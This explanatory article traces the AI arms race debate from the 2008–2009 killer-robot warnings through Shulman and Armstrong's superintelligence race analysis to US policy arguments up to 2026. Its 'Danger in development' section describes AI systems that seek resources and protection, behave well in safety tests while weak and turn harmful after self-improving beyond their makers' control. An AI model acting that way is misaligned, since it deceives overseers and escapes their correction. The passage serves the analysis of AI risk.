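# Arms races in advanced AI between the United States and other nations since 2009

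## What an AI arms race is and how the claim arose by 2009

"AI arms race" is the name that many officials and researchers give to the competition between the United States and other nations, above all China, over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some believe the United States is in a race that it has to win. Others think a race to build the most powerful systems would hurt everyone, including the winner. Some expect mutual threats to hold the rivals back, much as nuclear deterrence did, and others deny that there is a single race. The dispute took shape around 2009, at first over armed robots. Much of the confusion in it arises because people use the same words in different senses.

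### The terms

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power mainly in response to each other. Britain and Germany had a naval arms race before 1914. Germany enlarged its fleet to challenge the British, and Britain responded in 1909 by approving eight large warships in one year's programme. Two states that both buy more weapons every year because of a war elsewhere or domestic lobbying are not in an arms race.

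A security dilemma often drives such a race. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state that builds a missile shield may want only to survive an attack. But the shield weakens the deterrent effect of its neighbour's missiles, so the neighbour builds more, and both end up worse off even though neither wanted a war.

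Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A system that did better science than the best laboratories and better planning than the best general staffs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can only play chess. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general.) An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do the work of designing better AI systems. For example, if one generation of AI took two years to design the next, and each new generation worked twice as fast as the one before, the steps would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total would never reach four years, however many generations followed. This hypothetical example shows why some people expect a small lead to grow into a large one, though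 shortages of chips or slow experiments could stop the process early.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Meta, for example, used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

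### Three races under one name

The term "AI arms race" can mean a race to field AI weapons. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* uses it in this sense and says the race is "already under way". One early autonomous weapon it cites is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships that can find and shoot down incoming missiles without human intervention.

They may also mean a race for economic and technical leadership, in which each country tries to have the strongest industry and the best research. The NZ Herald quotes the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as saying, "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world." The quotation doesn't mention weapons, but it appears in an article about killer robots. Such shifts from one meaning to the other are common.

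An "AI arms race" may also mean a race to build superintelligence first. Carl Shulman analysed such a race in a 2009 paper, when hardly anyone in government was thinking about it.

The three races differ in what counts as winning. A weapons race has no end point, because each side can keep matching the other for as long as it can pay. Leadership in an industry is a ranking, and the country in second place may still grow rich. Only the race to superintelligence is supposed to have an end, on the theory that an intelligence explosion would put the first to arrive beyond everyone else's reach. Evidence for one of these races is therefore not evidence for the others. A count of armed drones, for example, is evidence about weapons but almost none about superintelligence. Spending on frontier models is harder to interpret, because the same chips and much the same models serve a company that wants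 customers and a government that wants superintelligence.

Only the weapons race plainly fits the definition of an arms race. Competition for leadership fits it when states want the lead to gain military power. The race to superintelligence fits it if the winner could use superintelligence to gain military power, which is disputed.

### Sharkey's warning

The weapons meaning entered public debate first. On 27 February 2008 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. In a release announcing the speech, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), his university said he saw "the first steps towards an international robot arms race".

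Most of his evidence was American. A Pentagon plan published in December 2007 proposed spending about $4 billion on unmanned systems by 2010, with the total expected to exceed $24 billion. More than 4,000 robots were on the ground in Iraq, and unmanned aircraft had flown 400,000 hours by October 2006. Humans still made every decision to use lethal force, but according to the release, the United States was giving priority to weapons that would choose their own targets.

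The release gives much less detail on other countries. It lists Canada, South Korea, South Africa, Singapore, Israel and unnamed European states as starting programmes, and China, Russia and India as embarking on unmanned combat aircraft, but gives no budget or number of machines for any of them. Its information on China comes from the Pentagon, whose planners were unsure what the Chinese were doing but conceded that China had the infrastructure to do the same as the United States. Sharkey's *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), an article for the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, is more definite, stating that South Korea and Israel had both deployed armed robots as border guards.

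He seems to have used "race" chiefly to mean that the weapons would spread because they were cheap and easy to copy. He put the price of a small drone with an autopilot and satellite navigation at around £250, and in the newsletter he attributed the race to falling prices and easier technology. He does not argue in the release or the article that China was building because America was building, as the strict definition requires. In the speech he worried most about terrorists copying the weapons, and Reuters' *Killer robots pose threat* (2008) opened with robots as militants' weapon of choice. ABC News was more cautious than the Sheffield release. Its story, which Sutton (2008) passed on to a mailing list in *Military robots*, said that such machines "may one day unleash" a race.

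Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports that Sharkey sought press attention because armed forces had begun to use unmanned vehicles for killing as well as for surveillance. The phrase was therefore partly a campaigner's, and it is reasonable to discount it a little for that. He also had a separate technical objection, that the AI of the day was far too poor for the job. He thought a robot could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and might shoot a child who held out an ice cream to it. In his newsletter article, he described the machines as "not bright enough to be called stupid". The first well-publicised warnings of a robot arms race thus rested on the weakness of AI, whereas those who fear a race to superintelligence worry that the machines will be too capable.

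### Singer's numbers

A year later P. W. Singer, a Brookings Institution analyst who had coordinated defence policy advice for Barack Obama's election campaign, brought the subject to a much wider American public with his book *Wired for War*. Its most quoted figure was the number of US ground robots in Iraq, which Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, puts at none at the invasion in 2003, 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. US forces also owned 5,331 drones, almost twice as many as their manned fighter planes.

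The exact figures are uncertain. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2009), gives a figure of about 5,000 robots in Iraq by 2005, twice Singer's number for the same date. Sharkey's figure of 4,000 in early 2008 is consistent with Singer's 12,000 only if the total roughly tripled within the year. But the number certainly rose from zero to thousands in five years.

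Most of the robots were not weapons, which matters more for the argument. The two common types, PackBot and Talon, went ahead of bomb-disposal teams to inspect and dismantle roadside bombs, which caused 40 per cent of American troop deaths in Iraq. An armed version of the Talon, called SWORDS, worked by remote control and had very little intelligence of its own. The political push began before the war. In 2000 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, John Warner, had a target written into the defence budget that one-third of ground combat vehicles should be driverless by 2015. Singer traces this mainly to a belief that the public would no longer tolerate casualties. The insurgency and domestic politics therefore explain the American build-up quite well, without reference to any rival's robots.

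In *Wired for War*, a talk on his book at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, Singer (2009) said that 43 countries besides the United States were working on military robotics, including Russia, China, Pakistan and Iran. He did not say how far any of the four had got, and the total counts a country with one laboratory project the same as a country with a fleet. In August 2009, *Wired for War: The Future of Military Robots* (Singer, 2009) reported that a US programme for a jet-powered combat drone had, by some accounts, inspired similar prototypes in seven countries: China, France, Israel, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. This is more telling because it describes one state's programme prompting others. But four of the seven were allies or close partners of the United States and were hardly arming against it, so imitation explains the list at least as well as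 rivalry does.

Singer doubted that the United States would stay ahead, for both historical and economic reasons. He argued that moving first gives no permanent advantage, since the British and the French were the first to use the tank but the Germans worked out how to use it better. Robots are also easier to build than aircraft carriers or atomic bombs. Anyone could assemble something like the army's hand-launched Raven drone for about $1,000, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had already flown four drones against Israel. Singer asked what it would mean for America to field "soldiers whose hardware is increasingly made in China" and whose software came from India. According to Gusterson's review, he also thought that countries with better-educated workforces and less dysfunctional arms procurement, especially in Asia, might overtake the United States.

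This claim that the lead will not last differs from Sharkey's claim that nobody will be able to recall the weapons. Singer's own word in the talk was "revolution". When an audience member asked whether 40 countries with such weapons might end in a world war, he replied that he was reluctant to make long-term projections. The evidence from 2008 and 2009 shows that military robots were spreading fast and that one country was far ahead, but it does not yet show rival states arming in response to one another.

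### Altmann and the case for a treaty

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund who had worked on disarmament for some 25 years, thought this was the time to act. His approach was preventive arms control, in which states agree to limit a weapon before they have it in large numbers and before their armed forces depend on it. In a 2009 book chapter, he applied the idea to uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no crew on board).

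Altmann (2010), in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, foresaw further dangers once other countries broke the United States' near-monopoly on armed drones. If both sides in a crisis had weapons that attacked without a human decision, a war could begin by accident and might escalate as far as nuclear war. New machines would also fall outside the wording of old treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for instance, capped tanks and combat aircraft, but states could dispute whether an armed drone counted as an aircraft, or build small armed ground vehicles that met none of the treaty's definitions. At a London meeting in May 2010, recorded in British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), he expected other states to follow if the American programmes succeeded. He was mostly predicting an arms race, in something close to the strict sense of the term.

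He thought export controls alone would not be enough. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, already restricted the sale of drones able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, but it left out many producers and did not limit what its members could deploy. He wanted prohibitions that bound every relevant country and included export rules. At a minimum, he wanted a human to decide on each use of a weapon.

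In 2009 Altmann, Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In its founding statement, the committee asked states to discuss banning armed autonomous systems, nuclear-armed robots and robot weapons in space, and limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems. Sparrow made a similar case that spring in *Predators or plowshares* (2009), observing that arguments for arms control matter most when the temptation to build the weapon is real. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK) also expected the West to lose its lead, the prospect that troubled Singer, and concluded that Western states should accept limits while they could still set the terms.

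In a 2010 interview about drones, Altmann admitted that governments had barely responded and that most AI researchers had not taken up the problem. One reason may be that the danger looked distant. He did not expect machines to match a human commander's judgement of a complex situation within ten or twenty years. But he also moved from the race for weapons to the race for superintelligence, saying that AI at or beyond the human level could bring "existential dangers". He added that a ban on developing it might require a supranational authority with a monopoly of legitimate force, because states that relied on their own armies would resist the inspections.

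### Chronology, 2009 to November 2026

- 2009: Sharkey, Altmann, Asaro and Sparrow found their committee; Shulman presents his paper on superintelligence.
- November 2012: The US Department of Defense issues a directive on autonomy in weapon systems.
- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- August 2017: An open letter from 116 AI and robotics figures warns the United Nations of a new arms race, as the New Statesman (2017) reports.
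- September 2017: Putin tells Russian students that the leader in AI will rule the world.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.
- November 2023: The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI.
- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
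- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI action plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- September 2026: Washington announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (on AI in general) with China, next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters.

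## The first analysis of a race to superintelligence, 2009 to 2011

Altmann mentioned AI beyond the human level only in passing, in an interview about drones. The year before, Carl Shulman (2009) had given a fuller analysis of a race for such AI in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a three-page paper he presented at a conference on computing and philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain. Shulman worked for the Singularity Institute, a small Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

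The paper starts from a prediction, shared by several writers, that people would create software as capable as a skilled human this century, either from scratch or by copying the workings of a brain. An intelligence explosion would follow, too fast for humans to deliberate or supervise. Some writers wanted regulation to slow the field and leave more time for safety. Others, who expected the same explosion, replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman responded to the second group by asking how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

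### The argument that regulation must fail

Vinge (1993) had already made the argument bluntly in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that each advance in automation brought such a compelling economic and military advantage that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. He also thought competition would defeat safety rules, since a machine with strict built-in rules would be less able than one without them.

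People kept making the argument after Shulman's reply. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes two versions from 2010. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons would meet "the same insuperable obstacles nuclear disarmament has faced", because such weapons bring strength and prestige and no international body could verify a ban. The philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American military would try to prevent advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites as typical of the case against domestic regulation.

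The nuclear precedent is mixed. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so containment has partly failed, but many more could have built them and did not. Tomasik cites stronger evidence against optimism from the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a new technology that it wanted and was able to develop.

Shulman's argument did not depend on settling that record, because a state's willingness to accept limits depends on what it stands to lose without them, and with AI it might lose far more. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a page on the forum LessWrong by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, summarises the 2009 argument as saying that AI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. As a counterpoint, it cites the physicist Mark Gubrud, who argued in 1997 that advanced manufacturing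 could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. AI might add to that effect.

### How a lead of months could become a gap of years

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong set out the differences from the nuclear race in an extended abstract, *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*. (Some later writers credit the 2009 paper to both men.) They cited *Wired for War*, Singer's book on military robots, but they thought drones were the lesser part of the problem. A state that falls slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones, so the balance between leading powers barely changes.

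They expected the large military effect to come from faster research. A government might run a secret project, gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use that time to start an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then lag by many generations of technology until its own explosion began.

Suppose the leader reaches the start of an intelligence explosion L months before its rival, and its research then runs g times as fast as before. While the rival spends L months reaching the same point, the leader does research that would have taken L × g months at the old pace. If, for illustration, the lead is six months and g is 10, the rival begins its own explosion behind by 60 months, or five years, of research at the old pace. On the calendar it is still six months behind, and it stays that far behind if its research then speeds up by the same factor. But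 the two forces now differ by five years of technology, and by more if g keeps rising. What L and g might be today is much disputed.

Could one government really be months or years ahead? Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first five nuclear powers.

| State | First test | Years after the previous state | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
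| United Kingdom | 1952 | 3 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 8 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 4 | 19 |

At g = 10, the shortest gap, three years, would equal thirty years of research. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme) and British scientists had formally taken part in it, so two of the gaps were shorter than they might have been. But the dates show only that long leads have happened. A bomb programme had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which took years of construction, and AI programmes might not be spaced out in the same way.

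A further difficulty is that the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. Shulman and Armstrong reply that keeping the monopoly by force would have taken a great deal of resources and many lives, and that a large enough speed-up would greatly reduce both. They are describing a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state overpower its rivals, including their nuclear forces, with acceptable losses of resources and lives. They say that a gap of many generations is much more likely than a gap of one to let the leader disarm its nuclear rivals safely. This is surely right, but it leaves open how likely safe disarmament is in either case.

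### Danger in development

The main danger of nuclear weapons is their use, but the Manhattan Project also faced one possible catastrophe during development, a test explosion that would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Its scientists made informal calculations, judged this extremely improbable and went ahead. A more formal analysis confirmed their judgement in 1946, after the first tests. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, because the risk looked negligible and nobody had to make that choice.

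They thought the risk with AI was not negligible. They feared loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and can no longer be corrected or stopped. Their concern relied on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with protection against attack, so systems with very different goals would have reason to seek both, even if they did not resent their makers. Such a system might behave well in safety tests while it was weak, then do great harm once it had improved itself.

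A race makes this worse because everyone shares the risk of an accident while the first to finish takes most of the gain. For example, a state that gives its AI more computing power can run it faster or in many more copies, which speeds up research but leaves humans unable to follow in detail what the system does. The states most likely to lead are those most optimistic or most cavalier about the danger. The race would therefore favour a government that underestimated the risk, even if the average government judged it correctly. Shulman, Armstrong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned this reasoning into a formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, which MIRI summarises.

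Policymakers seem to have been slow to take up the point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still describes loss of control as less familiar than the other dangers of a race, such as automating nuclear decisions.

The 2011 abstract is more hopeful than much of what followed. It says humanity could "very probabl[y]" avoid these risks, given plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort. On that view, haste is the main problem. The *Summary* (2026) of a draft international agreement from MIRI, where Shulman had worked, says instead that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and so proposes to prohibit it. That view gives reason to oppose even a project with no rivals.

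### More to gain from an agreement, and more in the way

Shulman and Armstrong argued that the case for an agreement on AI is stronger than the case for nuclear arms control because the alternative is worse. Deterrence among nuclear powers has been fairly stable, and those powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear state need not be an overwhelming threat. But a single state that develops an AI capable of an intelligence explosion exposes every other state to a possible accident or to domination. They gave special weight to the risk of an accident because they thought an AI that killed billions would probably leave no survivors, whereas survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could probably rebuild.

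The obstacles are larger too. AI is dual-use, meaning the same work serves civilian and military ends, and each small advance brings economic benefits long before any danger appears. A government would have to give up known gains to reduce a distant and uncertain risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies much the same difference in later scholarship, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They preferred an agreement for states to develop AI more slowly, with stricter safety measures, and share the benefits.

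The parties to such an agreement need a way to check that the others are keeping it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable plants. AI research, they wrote, needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. Cheating would also be harder to punish. Other states can sanction a government that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a state that had secretly started an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions. Inspectors would therefore have to catch violations early, even though violations are especially hard to see in AI research. Specialists remain doubtful. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI that matches humans across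 most intellectual work.

Early AI might make an agreement easier to keep. Shulman suggested in his first paper that AI systems could search the results of mass surveillance for signs of forbidden research. Elsewhere he proposed machine inspectors that could report only violations, so that a state could give them full access without exposing its other secrets. The 2011 abstract added that if the first advanced systems caused no catastrophe but gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could force everyone to follow safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps.

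This last proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. It works only after somebody has won, and only if the winner built a safe system while racing. Shulman and Armstrong warn that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent, perhaps as a totalitarian state. Enforcement by the winner would look to a rival much like the domination it had feared, which gives the rival a reason to race harder.

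### Speed, secrecy and diffusion

The argument depends on AI research speeding up greatly in a short time. Shulman had examined this assumption with Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who described their joint talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They reasoned that the size of the jump depends on what limits AI progress. If the limit is hardware, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left to run more copies, and the intelligence explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware improves. In that case, if hardware doubles in power every two years, a six-month lead gives a country about 19 per cent more computing power, which is unlikely to be enough to disarm a nuclear state.

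If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing idea. Once they find it, they can run many copies of the AI at once, and the intelligence explosion is sudden. Sandberg expected this case to give the first mover strong advantages and to create incentives to compromise on safety. The winner-take-all race analyzed in 2011 depends on a similar scenario.

Today's systems partly fit both cases. As in the first, the largest developers train frontier models on nearly as much hardware as they can get. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so the same machines can immediately run many copies, as in the second.

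However, more copies may not speed up research proportionally. *Why early singularities are softer* argues that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten, because experiments take time and the next step often depends on their results. Sandberg was writing about humans, but AI researchers would have to wait for experiments too. Manufacturing may also speed up much less than research, so a state with a five-year lead in design would still need time to build and test the weapons that would neutralise its rival's submarines and missiles.

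The second assumption is secrecy. Shulman and Armstrong pictured an "in-house" government project, and a reader commenting on their abstract asked whether they should also consider an arms race between corporations such as IBM. Tomasik expected the US military to confiscate such a project from Google or Facebook at some point. So far, companies build the frontier models and sell access to them, so rivals can see roughly what the leader's products can do. Secrecy would have a disadvantage, since, as Tomasik also notes, competing teams that stop sharing what they know about controlling AI would also stop sharing what they know about making it more capable.

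The third assumption is that technology spreads more slowly than the leader advances. The 2011 abstract names this balance as an intended subject of study. In the illustration, theft or imitation shortens L. A rival that obtains the leader's system after one month instead of six begins ten months behind at the old pace, rather than five years. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, L is close to zero for anyone with enough hardware to run it. I find this assumption the weakest of the three, given how much information about the Manhattan Project reached Moscow despite wartime security.

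### The inputs in 2011 and now

The statement that AI research needs only skilled people and computers is still literally true, but ordinary computers are no longer enough at the frontier. McGinnis even argued in 2010 that such research could take place in a garage, as Kaj_Sotala and colleagues report. Meta used at least 16,000 H100 chips for Llama 3.1, far too many for a garage. At up to 700 watts each, they draw about 11 megawatts before any cooling. Frontier training now needs large specialised equipment that outsiders can identify, which the 2011 abstract treated as the mark of a nuclear programme. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer was more accurate in 2015, when he argued that the growing role of governments and large corporations could make AI easier to regulate.

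A limit on frontier training would therefore not require monitoring every computer in a country. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty that bans large-scale training, overseen by an international body. But he would also restrict research, which brings back the problem of monitoring people.

Finding a data centre does not show what its owners use it for, and Scher acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. *Dual Use Deception*, an article in the journal International Organization, explains why this matters for any treaty. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, and states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to limit such technology. The 2011 worry about intrusion therefore still applies, though for a different reason.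 The original reason may also become more relevant again, because each improvement in training methods reduces the number of chips that a violator would have to hide.

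## The case that the United States is in a race and must win it

Scher and others would forbid the largest training runs by treaty. Many American officials and AI executives doubt that any such treaty will come in time, and conclude that the United States should build the most capable systems before China does. They usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, with superintelligence as the step after it. They disagree about policy, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

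1. Advanced AI will decide which states hold military and economic power.
2. China is close behind the United States and will not stop.
3. The country that leads will set the terms for everyone else.
4. A secure lead gives the leader time to make its systems safe.
5. Therefore the United States should build fast and deny its rivals the means to catch up.

People who do not fear losing control of AI can conclude that the United States must win the race without accepting the claim about safety, while people who fear it a good deal can support much the same policy only if they accept that claim. The position therefore has an odd mix of supporters, from people who regard AI regulation as red tape to people who think AI could escape human control.

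### Why a lead would matter so much

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the essay on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he distinguishes superintelligence from weapons such as stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, much as Shulman and Armstrong had distinguished it from drones in 2011. He writes that with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

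Like Shulman and Armstrong, Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to come from faster research. Billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how a technological gap affects a battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open an equally wide gap and allow the leader to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces.

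The Gulf War supports only part of this. It showed what better sensors and guided bombs do to tanks in a desert, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides no evidence about submarines. For submarines, Aschenbrenner relies on forecasts of better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and cheap missile interceptors. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow it down.

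Officials usually make a weaker claim. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", three senior officials write that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. That claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the stronger claim only conditionally. He writes that if larger models keep improving at a predictable rate, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics, but he adds that it "is not a given". The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it also gives the United States much less reason to fear coming second.

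### Why China counts as close

Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models at the time as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected that once China's leaders took AGI seriously, the country would "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms" to catch up.

The building part depends on chips and electricity. He estimated that Huawei's AI chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent from Nvidia, the leading American designer, but he thought China could bear the cost. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most 12 per cent of the total, so if it cost China three times as much, the whole data centre would cost less than a quarter more. He called the number of such chips that Chinese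 factories can make a critical open question. He was more confident about electricity, because China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has.

Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and thought the Western lead in them might soon be as useful as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he considered security at American laboratories so poor that Chinese spies could steal the methods, or a finished model. Some people argued that stolen methods would be useless without the experience of the engineers who devised them. He answered that Chinese engineers already knew how to train large models, and that a thief could explain the rest in an hour's phone call. On this account, the United States could keep China further behind by guarding its laboratories better.

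Members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in 2024 that the gap between leading American and Chinese models was "quickly closing", as quoted in InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China was second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Segal adds that the Chinese state has spent a decade speeding the transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces, and that the Communist Party clearly controls the companies.

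In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China has been slower to build than Aschenbrenner's essay suggested it would be.

One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, gave a reason not to wait for better evidence. He told Axios in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that Americans should expect to be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and should not count on their intelligence agencies to warn them. The advice is prudent after so many intelligence failures. But anyone who follows it will never find a reason to slow down, because a lack of evidence of Chinese progress could always mean that the progress is hidden.

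### What the winner would do with the lead

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the prize as commercial, saying that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world" (quoted in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*). Aschenbrenner's concern is political freedom. He argues that past dictatorships always ended because soldiers mutinied or people rebelled. A ruler with an obedient robot army and machines that could detect disloyalty would face neither danger, and might rule forever. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he bases his case for America on trust in societies that can correct their errors.

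Amodei says that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that he has also written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, which would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. In the same January essay, he named AI companies as the next tier of risk and admitted that this was awkward for him as the head of one.

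Aschenbrenner's most distinctive argument is that a large lead would make AI development safer. He expects that somebody will have to pause during the intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, to check that the new systems are under control. A country two years ahead could do this without losing its lead, he argues, but one only two months ahead will race on without precautions.

He considers a treaty at that stage fanciful. The United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring victory if a few months' lead is decisive. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence,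 and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says ultimately depends on American power.

### From the argument to policy

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made ten key recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the necessary goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

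When Axios asked how the commission had weighed the danger of losing control, Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He added that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront. Preferring American to Chinese control does not address the danger Axios asked about, which is that neither government would be able to control the system.

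Eight months later the White House set out an action plan that leaves most of the building to private companies. Officials told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider steering AI funds away from states with burdensome AI laws. They also promised faster permits for data centres and power plants, and tighter export controls. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said in the accompanying release that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable", according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. The plan also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks, but it places no general restraints on the companies.

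They also want the United States to lead in open-weight models, because these could become the world's standard. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of denying rivals the means to compete. On the government's web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, officials promise to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but anyone in China can download an open-weight model. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Yi-34B, a Chinese model that had essentially the same design as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. He would tighten security at the laboratories. The White House cares more about having the world build on American technology, and accepts that rivals will get some of it.

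### Speed, or a lead to spend

The difference between these supporters became public in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. President Trump refused. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he said the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump.

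Amodei still wanted America to win. He wrote in the same essay that declining to build AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models from theft, and stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers without permission. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, his company, Anthropic, has argued that America's task is now "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the measures Amodei wants, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

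Trump argues that America would lose its lead by slowing down, while Amodei argues that the lead is what allows America to slow down. Which of them is right depends heavily on how much safety measures would reduce that lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, at a time when America had ten times China's compute. If that is roughly correct, the White House gains very little against China by opposing regulation.

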